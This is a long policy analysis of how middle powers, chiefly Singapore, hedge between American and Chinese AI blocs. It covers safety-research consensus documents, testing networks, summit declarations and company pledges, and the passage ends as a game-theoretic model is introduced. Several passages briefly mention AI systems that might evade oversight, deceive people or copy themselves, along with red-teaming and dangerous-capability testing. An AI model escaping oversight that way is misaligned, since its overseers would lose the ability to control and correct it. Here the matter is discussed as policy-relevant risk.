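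China has also invited Singapore to join WAICO. In MDDI's answer to parliament on 9 September 2026, the minister, Josephine Teo, said the government would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China. She noted that Singapore holds a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and argued that its overall relationship with each partner matters more than any single initiative. Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision since. Tran argues that states deliberately delay such commitments when they cannot tell whose technology or rules will prevail, because a wrong choice may be hard to reverse. Singapore may also just be waiting to see whether WAICO does anything.

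Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have already joined WAICO, while only Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica. *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Yam News, reports that Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed at WAICO's founding and that Brunei and Vietnam followed two weeks later. The article quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, who thinks membership would give Singapore more say over AI standards if WAICO turns out to be substantial and independent. Other analysts warn of American technology sanctions.

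Washington has become less tolerant of hedging since Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for members, according to Wong and colleagues. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports that by August the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners that signing the declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

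Singapore's commercial ties are more balanced than its memberships. TikTok has a headquarters there, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have offices. The national research programme AI Singapore built earlier versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on American open models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Downloading Qwen required very little of Singapore, so this is weak evidence of hedging, but it means Singaporean engineers have worked closely with both countries' models. Wong and colleagues add that Singapore has so little land and energy that it has had to seek influence through rules and agenda-setting instead of data-centre capacity.

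### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which AI safety research should come first. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. Its members included Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chairs, and on research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British safety institute and NIST, the American standards agency, among others. Everyone at the conference could comment on the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds to keep the points most participants agreed on.

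About 15 of the contributors came from Chinese institutions, eight of them from Tsinghua. None came from a large Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. That changed when Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists staff from four big Chinese technology companies.

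| Contributors | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese research bodies | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI | Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT |
| Large Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| American AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
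| Officials from other governments | Britain, Japan, South Korea, France, the Netherlands, the EU | Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, the EU |
| US federal agencies | None | None apparent |

CAICT is a think tank under China's industry ministry, so the Chinese state had at least an indirect presence in 2026. The Emirati company G42 also sent someone.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus sorts technical AI safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. For example, an "uplift study" compares how well people do a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result. Control covers what happens after release, including monitoring, off-switches and ways to oversee systems that might try to evade oversight.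 The document does not cover research on AI policy.

No government signed the 2025 Consensus, and its contributors spoke only for themselves. It therefore did not spread a safety norm even at the lowest level, which would be a text that both the US and Chinese governments endorse. It is useful as groundwork for comparable tests, since American and Chinese scientists now have an agreed list of what needs testing.

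### Which topics rivals can share

Song and colleagues call some topics "areas of mutual interest", meaning that a developer or country would gain from sharing work on them even with a competitor. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about aviation safety. Their examples include the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which company risk procedures work.

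Dangerous capabilities are a harder case. A country that finds a new model can help criminals worldwide may want to warn others. But Song and colleagues note that methods for bringing out a model's more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. A good evaluator needs those methods, because a test that misses a dangerous ability may make an unsafe model look safe.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Song and colleagues cite, gives a fuller account of the dangers. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these questions to four kinds of work.

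| Kind of work | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing a training run used | Easier | It can check claims already made without revealing much else |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Easier | They mostly write down what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software for safety research | Harder | The same tools can speed up ordinary AI development, and a partner could tamper with them |
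| Evaluations, such as tests for help with chemical or biological weapons | Harder | They can involve national security secrets |

Even the easier topics have problems. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it, and states often use standards bodies to favour their own companies. Expecting developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons raises greater difficulties. The United States and China could probably agree that developers should run such tests, and when they should report a result, long before agreeing to show each other the tests.

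### What changed in 2026

Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, "societal resilience", because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them. This area covers preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand failures and attacks.

The Consensus also gave more attention to open-weight models, which it put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It recommends that developers test for the worst misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining a model for harm, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. This recommendation matters most for China, whose companies lead in open models. An Alibaba employee was among the contributors, but no company, including Alibaba, is known to have delayed or changed a release because of the Consensus, and only such a change would count at the most demanding level.

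A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act with little human help. They include "least privilege", which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires, and "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is running. For each principle, the report describes relevant rules or guidance from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, along with developers' technical practices. Safety engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can therefore look up how their duties correspond. This is the closest Singapore's work has come to shared technical practice between the two sides, although comparing rules is still some way short of having both sides run the same test.

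Singapore's AI safety institute also held a contest in 2026 to find weaknesses in AI agents. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* links the contest to agents' growing access to sensitive information.

### AI Verify and its American mapping

Singapore's testing tools are older than the Consensus. The government launched AI Verify in 2022 and published its code in 2023. Companies use the toolkit to run software tests on their own AI systems for fairness, explainability and robustness. They also answer questions about their procedures, with documents as evidence, under eleven principles such as human oversight and accountability. The toolkit produces a report that the company can show to customers or regulators. AI Verify is voluntary and has no pass mark.

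The original software tests suited conventional systems, such as a model that scores loan applications. Singapore released a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024. It combines benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

In October 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping that shows which parts of AI Verify correspond to which parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the main voluntary American guide. For example, a bank in Singapore that has recorded who may overrule its loan-scoring model can use the mapping to find where the same record helps to meet the American guidance, instead of starting again. A middle power has thus made its rules compatible with a superpower's. But Singapore is not known to have published a similar mapping with a Chinese agency, so the work has connected Singapore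 to the United States without connecting the United States to China. The work also concerns ordinary business risks more than catastrophic ones.

Tran, who compares AI to medicines, would still see value in this kind of institution. Regulators approve medicines through trials, staged release and later monitoring, even when nobody fully understands how a drug works. But both sides have to trust such a procedure for AI, and Chinese officials have little reason to rely on one they did not help design.

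### Joint tests without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the main group in which governments test models together. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Neither China nor its AI safety body belongs to it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

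American, British and Singaporean experts led its first trial, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Bucknall and colleagues note that the trial used two members' software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. It was meant mainly to find out whether different institutes could test the same model and get comparable results, and less to judge Llama itself.

In a second exercise, the institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Malay and Swahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private information. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human graders, so an institute that relied only on automated grading could misjudge a model's safety. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, including whether they leaked sensitive data or assisted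 fraud.

Singapore played a leading part in these exercises, which are full examples of comparable testing, but they took place within a group that excludes China. The institutes tested how models behave in Mandarin with no evaluators from China. Chinese researchers and companies have joined Singapore's discussions of what to test, and American and allied governments have joined its tests, but no public testing exercise has yet included both sides.

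### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. Singapore led the work and drew on its own earlier framework for companies. The guide sets out seven principles for organisations to follow, including transparency, fairness, safety and accountability, and provides a template for assessing risks. It is voluntary and was written mainly for conventional AI. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025.

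ASEAN includes seven WAICO members and two Pax Silica members, so governments that now belong to different blocs have endorsed the same guide. It is a minimal agreement among countries that buy AI, and neither superpower is a party to it. It also does not require foreign developers to test frontier models before offering them in the region. CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair* (2026) reports that Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. That will give it a chance to strengthen the guide, though the members' lack of a common position on the two blocs may make this harder.

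### Whether technical exchange is a first step

The hosts called the 2025 Consensus "a significant international milestone" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD. The best argument for that view comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have endangered both. Later the two countries worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them reach arms control agreements. Bucknall and colleagues use both examples to show that rivals can share safety technology without giving away their weapons. Governments can also write a treaty about something more easily once scientists have agreed how to measure it.

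The comparison is imperfect because the American and Soviet governments ran those nuclear projects themselves, whereas individuals wrote the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues state that it is "not a policy document". In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, it is coordination (recognising a common view) rather than collaboration (carrying out a task together).

Critics can therefore object that the scientists agreed on research topics, which bind no government or laboratory. The choice of topics strengthens this objection, since Bengio and colleagues recommend shared research partly because participants give up little or no competitive advantage. Agreement on such topics is poor evidence that a company would delay a profitable model, or that a government would force it to. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers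 need stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, a better research agenda will not solve the most urgent part of the problem.

It is also uncertain how much of the agreement is due to Singapore. American and Chinese scientists already had other ways to meet, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which several members of the planning committee had attended. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The scientists might well have produced a similar list elsewhere. Singapore's contribution is easier to see in 2026, when employees of Huawei, which has been on the American trade blacklist since 2019, took part in the same process as employees of OpenAI. Few other governments could have hosted both companies without one side suspecting the host's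 motives.

A joint test would be a more convincing next step than a third list of priorities. An American and a Chinese evaluator could start by each downloading the same open-weight model, so neither would need access to the other country's secrets. They could run the same harmless questions in Moonshot, compare results and work out why they differed. That would at least give both sides comparable testing, though on an easy topic.

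Singapore's government seems to agree that scientific exchange is not enough. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were accelerating, and instead called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (CNA, 2026) reports that the proposal includes common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international body. Unlike the Consensus, a convention would need the consent of governments.

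## AI summits, military AI conferences and United Nations bodies

Singapore's proposed convention would go well beyond existing government agreements on AI safety, which are mostly non-binding declarations. Many of these declarations came out of conferences hosted by middle powers. One series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Another series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain. Britain and France are at the upper edge of the middle-power category, but neither could have settled AI safety rules without the United States and China.

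### Who endorsed each text

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China as participants. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, but not the United States, signed the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris. Both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi.

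The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from one of the military AI conferences, lists 45 endorsing states, which do not include the United States or China. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states endorsed the earlier text from The Hague, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China endorsed neither that text nor the one from Seoul, which is correct only for Seoul.

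| Gathering | Host | Main text | Severe risks | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Yes | No |
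| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | None specified, apart from risks to reliable information | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | None | Yes | Yes |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action | General risks of military AI | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with others | Blueprint for Action | Loss of human control; AI used to develop weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No |
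| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Pathways to Action | Weapons without human responsibility or proper testing | No | No |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain invited China to Bletchley over the objections of politicians in the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

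On the first day, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a world first. The signatories agreed on what the risks were but took on few obligations. They resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about dangerous capabilities but did not require it.

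The practical work took place on the second day, without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing new models. No Chinese company took part. Britain had kept China in the summit by including it in the declaration while leaving it out of the work on testing.

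This arrangement served Britain well. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the results included the world's first AI safety institute and the review that became the International AI Safety Report.

Six months later in Seoul, ministers were much more specific. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to someone seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They also planned to define, in time for the Paris summit, when such risks become severe. China joined the talks but did not sign, according to The Independent. It is unclear whether the wording was the reason, since China was also missing from the vaguer declaration that ten national leaders and the EU adopted the day before.

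South Korea gained company pledges, discussed below, which the Korean companies Samsung and Naver signed. Its loss became clear in Paris, where the final statement contained no thresholds. The signatories only commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made at them.

### Paris and New Delhi

France broadened the summit's agenda to include jobs, energy and open models. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* says this made consensus harder but helped France attract investment, and puts the commitments France announced at more than €109 billion. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

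China gained from the American refusal. It had sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing. The state-run China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the absence of the United States made China's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. France had intended to host a common forum, but it also gave Beijing an opportunity to present itself as the more cooperative superpower.

A year later, India's summit declaration regained US support and kept China's. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later reported 91. India also announced investments that Fortune's headline put at about $200 billion.

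The declaration is about spreading AI's benefits. The signatories covered skills, energy, science and affordable access to computing, and repeatedly "took note" of voluntary platforms and charters. In their one section on security, they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and did not mention weapons, loss of control or testing for dangerous capabilities. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

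A draft dated 10 February, circulated to EU governments as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), contains the same security paragraph word for word, so India does not seem to have traded away a stronger text at the last minute. The draft had already been revised, so earlier versions may have been stronger. But India had put development first from the start, and many of the countries it invited have more reason to worry about being left without AI than about a frontier model escaping control.

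The companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul they had pledged to set limits on severe risks. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that in New Delhi they made two voluntary commitments, one of which was to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity.

India joined Pax Silica in the same period, but China, a military rival, still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. This could mean that a state can take a side on supply chains and still bring both superpowers together, or that China had nothing to lose by endorsing the declaration.

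### The military conferences

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on military AI. About 2,000 delegates came to the 2023 summit in The Hague (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). The governments there acknowledged that the use of military AI "differs per state" and called for more discussion (REAIM, 2023). Both the United States and China could accept this text.

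In Seoul the following year, more than 60 countries endorsed guidelines on human control, risk assessment and weapons of mass destruction. *International Guidelines for Military AI* reports that China and about 30 others did not. The guidelines also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control such decisions when they met in Peru two months later, in November 2024.

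This is the clearest case of both governments accepting a specific safety norm that a middle power had promoted. South Korea deserves only a little of the credit, however, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, American officials had been pressing China to follow, and China accepted the norm from Washington after declining to endorse it in Seoul.

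Spain tried to get countries to put the earlier REAIM documents into practice, and the signatories of REAIM (2026) declared that it was time to start. Their 20 principles include clear chains of command, robust testing, and sharing information on national oversight where security allows. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Spain kept the substance of the text, but its supporters are mostly European governments. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, points out that this was the first REAIM document that no superpower supported, and doubts that there will be another summit.

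The Dutch and the South Koreans got more from the series because they used it to bring military AI to the United Nations. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution they had proposed on the subject.

### What became of the Seoul company pledges

A declaration by governments affects AI safety only if developers change what they do. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced in May 2024, came closest to achieving that because both American and Chinese companies signed them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text.

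Sixteen companies promised that, before the Paris summit, they would each publish a safety framework for severe risks. Each would assess its models before release, set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough. Keeping this last promise would meet the most demanding standard for a safety norm, which is that it changes what a company releases.

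Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, shows which companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. The table groups the companies by where they are headquartered.

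| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 (Canada's Cohere, the UAE's G42 and South Korea's Naver) |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, recorded Z.ai's framework as published in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The next edition, its *AI Safety Index* (2026), corrected this and, like METR, reports that Z.ai has no published framework. It does credit Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese developers and having some protection against risks from models it uses internally.

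Z.ai has meanwhile become one of the companies for which the pledge matters most. On 16 June 2026 it released the weights of GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI. American evaluators finished their assessment on 8 July, 22 days after anyone could download the model. In August Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Z.ai may have tested both models thoroughly, but it has published no thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether either model crossed one.

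The American signatories published their frameworks and then weakened the most important part. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long wanted tougher action and that its reviewers mostly share that view, though the change at Anthropic is a matter of public record.

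Anthropic and OpenAI now say they favour having the option to pause, provided that other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Competition has thus weakened the pledge, as race dynamics would predict. It has also made an agreement between the superpowers more necessary, because the companies have made their restraint depend on one.

The pledges may have had more influence in China than the missing frameworks suggest. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own AI Safety Commitments, whose language the Carnegie Endowment found strikingly similar to that of Seoul. The companies promised to red-team for severe threats, be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and create security teams. The norm had apparently spread to companies that would not sign a foreign document.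 But American developers had made many of the same promises to the White House in July 2023, so the Chinese companies might have adopted them even without the Seoul summit.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 is equally hard to attribute to the Seoul summit. The pledge describes this sort of restraint, but Anthropic had published its own policy on dangerous capabilities eight months before the summit.

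### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Summit hosts choose the guests and subjects, whereas every member state has a seat in the United Nations General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent AI bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations on the resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus without a recorded vote, and neither superpower blocked it.

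The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarize the evidence relevant to policy without recommending policies, and their mandate excludes military AI. In the Dialogue, governments discuss the findings with companies and researchers. Neither body can impose requirements on states or developers.

The United States objected even to this when the panel's members came up for approval. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats described the panel as an overreach by the UN. Its members still include two Americans and two Chinese scientists, so it can bring together experts from both countries without the American government's support.

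The Dialogue's first session was due in Geneva in July 2026. At a UN conference on AI there on 6 July, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that "we may be the last generation" able to set the terms for living with machines, Axios reported.

### The decision on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have met under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

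The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each have blocked the decision, but none did. A middle power helped prepare it, since a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, had chaired the expert talks since 2024. Any of the three could still use the consensus rule to weaken the text or block it in 2028. The subject is also narrower than frontier AI, because rules on weapons would not affect how a company tests a chatbot that could help make a pathogen.

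### Keeping both sides in the room

This record can be read in the hosts' favour. American and Chinese officials attended the same conferences through three years of export controls and blacklistings, even when they did not intend to sign anything. This fits Tran's theory that technically capable states between the superpowers can act as brokers. Bletchley is the strongest evidence for it, because Britain got both governments to acknowledge the possibility of catastrophic harm when neither had much to gain from doing so alongside the other.

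The less favourable reading is that hosts won the support of both superpowers by asking for little. Both support three of the seven texts. At Bletchley, governments described a danger without agreeing what to do about it. In The Hague they agreed mainly to keep talking, and in New Delhi they left out severe risks. When hosts sought agreement on particular dangers or practices, as at both Seoul meetings and A Coruña, China did not support the text, and at A Coruña the United States did not either.

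Over about two and a half weeks in February 2026, the United States declined to endorse the military principles in A Coruña, voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Of the three, the declaration contained the least about oversight.

American support also appears to depend on the administration in office. The Paris statement was nearly as thin on safety as New Delhi's, yet the United States declined to endorse it, three weeks after a new administration had taken office. Before that change, the United States endorsed every text in the table, including the most specific ones. China's choices are harder to explain by a change of government. It has supported broad declarations and UN bodies but stayed out of the detailed texts that South Korea and Spain produced. A host in 2024 could therefore get American but not Chinese support for specific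 language, while a host in 2026 could get neither.

The second reading fits the documents better, while the first fits the meetings. India took the substance out of its declaration more because severe risks were not its priority than to please the superpowers, but the effect was the same. Britain split its summit into two days, which suggests a more useful method in which the host keeps a general text for everyone and pursues specific work with willing participants. The weakness of this method is that China was outside the specific work from the start, and the testing network that grew out of it still has no Chinese member.

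## Whether hedging has sped up or slowed down the race

Middle powers may affect the race more through what they buy, host and sell than through summit declarations, none of which is known to have slowed a superpower's AI development. Speeding up the race can mean that the superpowers gain computing power faster, that the gap between them narrows, or that they take less care, and any of these can happen without the others. Smuggling a chip to China narrows the American lead without adding to the world's supply, while a new power station in the Gulf could let both sides run more chips without changing the lead.

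### What the superpowers are trying to win

Whether a hedging state helps or harms a superpower depends on what that superpower is trying to win. AI Frontiers finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has settled on a goal, and describes three competing ones.

If the aim is military, each side wants to build the strongest AI systems first and keep them from the other. Third states then matter mainly as places where chips and secrets can leak to the other side. When a Chinese developer rents an Nvidia chip in Johor, Washington counts it as a loss, even though an American company profited from selling the chip. Hedging helps the side that is behind, and the leader responds by tightening its controls.

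If the aim of the race is economic, AI is more like oil, and whoever sells the most wins. A state that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips is a customer of both countries. Export controls then hurt the seller, and hedging mostly keeps both sellers competing on price and quality. This version of the race is the mildest for middle powers, because any of them that can pay can take part.

The last aim is a sphere of influence, in which a superpower trades access to AI for loyalty. Here the superpowers are competing for the hedging state itself, so both must keep making it offers as long as it refuses to choose.

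The same act can have a different effect on each aim. When Humain launched an Arabic model built by China's MiniMax, China gained no computing power, so the military balance didn't change. But American developers lost a sale, and in a contest for influence the launch could count as a partial defection. Washington has pursued all three aims at once. Its November 2026 rule on remote access suits a military contest, its export programme suits an economic one, and its demand that Pax Silica partners choose a side suits a contest for influence.

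### Leakage: who uses the chips

Suppose American users hold 80 units of computing power and Chinese users hold 20, a ratio of 4 to 1. Ten of the American units then move to a data centre in a hedging state.

| Who uses the ten units | American units | Chinese units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| American and Chinese firms, half each | 75 | 25 | 3 to 1 |
| The host's own companies and agencies | 70 | 20 | 3.5 to 1 |
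| Chinese firms | 70 | 30 | 2.3 to 1 |

The world total is 100 units in every row. The ratio depends on who uses the chips, and location matters only because it affects who uses them. The Abu Dhabi campus, which the UAE has reserved largely for American cloud companies, belongs near the top of the table. Johor was closer to the second row before November 2026.

The real shift was probably much smaller than five units in a hundred. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sellers have delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide since 2022. The rough figure of 216,000 H100 equivalents for Chinese use in Malaysia, which itself rests on an assumption, is about 1 percent of that. Moving one unit in the example instead of five gives:

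79 ÷ 21 ≈ 3.8

Chinese companies may rent far more than this in total. The same post estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents of cloud computing, so the actual amount is highly uncertain. Much of that computing could be in the United States or other countries that do not hedge. The upper limit on smuggling is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, smuggled chips are unlikely to reach the millions that China would need to narrow the gap significantly.

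But national totals can understate how much leakage helps a single company. In late 2024 xAI trained its models on 100,000 H100s, so 216,000 would be enough to put one or two Chinese developers in contention. Leakage can also involve chips that Washington does not allow to be sold to China at all. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to the founder of Megaspeed, which became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

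Chinese companies evidently value the rented chips. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were trying to rent more abroad in early November, ahead of possible new American restrictions. They had stockpiled Dutch machines and Korean memory in the same way, but they cannot store rented computing time, and an operator that loses its licence has to cut off their access. By 1 December Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

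Leakage has the strongest evidence of any channel. It narrowed the American lead, probably by a little at the national level and by more for a few Chinese developers. Its effect should weaken if Washington enforces the November rule.

### Added capacity: when exports create computing power

In the example, sending chips abroad moves computing power without creating any. That is a fair description while advanced chips are scarce.

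It stops being true when something else runs short. Suppose American firms own 80 units but have electricity for only 70, while China runs all 20 of its own. The ratio of working units is 3.5 to 1. If the ten idle units go to Abu Dhabi and American firms use them there, the ratio rises to 4 to 1 and the world's working total rises from 90 to 100. If Chinese firms rent half of those ten, the ratio falls to 3 to 1, but both sides still have more working units than before. A host state that relieves a power shortage therefore speeds up AI development whoever its tenants are.

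Exports can also increase the total supply of chips over several years if foreign orders persuade chipmakers to build more factories, and this may matter more later than it does now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's supply and have grown by taking a larger share. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as total production does. A chip shipped to the Gulf today probably displaces some ordinary use, such as ranking social media posts. In a few years it might displace frontier training, and by then a host that brought new electricity or money would make a real difference.

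Hedging states' additions have been small so far. The Gulf's and Kazakhstan's largest new sites were due to start with 200 and 50 megawatts, respectively. All of Stargate UAE, at $30 billion over several years, equals about 3 percent of one year of the industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies raised their share of the world's computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, even as Johor's data centers boomed. These shares measure ownership, not rental use, but hedging states clearly did not stop American companies from increasing their lead as owners.

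As of December 2026, added data-centre capacity speeds up the race only slightly. It could become the most important way hedging affects the pace of the race if the Gulf builds the gigawatts of capacity it has announced while data centres elsewhere wait for power.

### Bidding: a game with two sellers

The fear is that each superpower will drop its conditions to outbid the other for an undecided state. A small game-theoretic model shows when that would happen.

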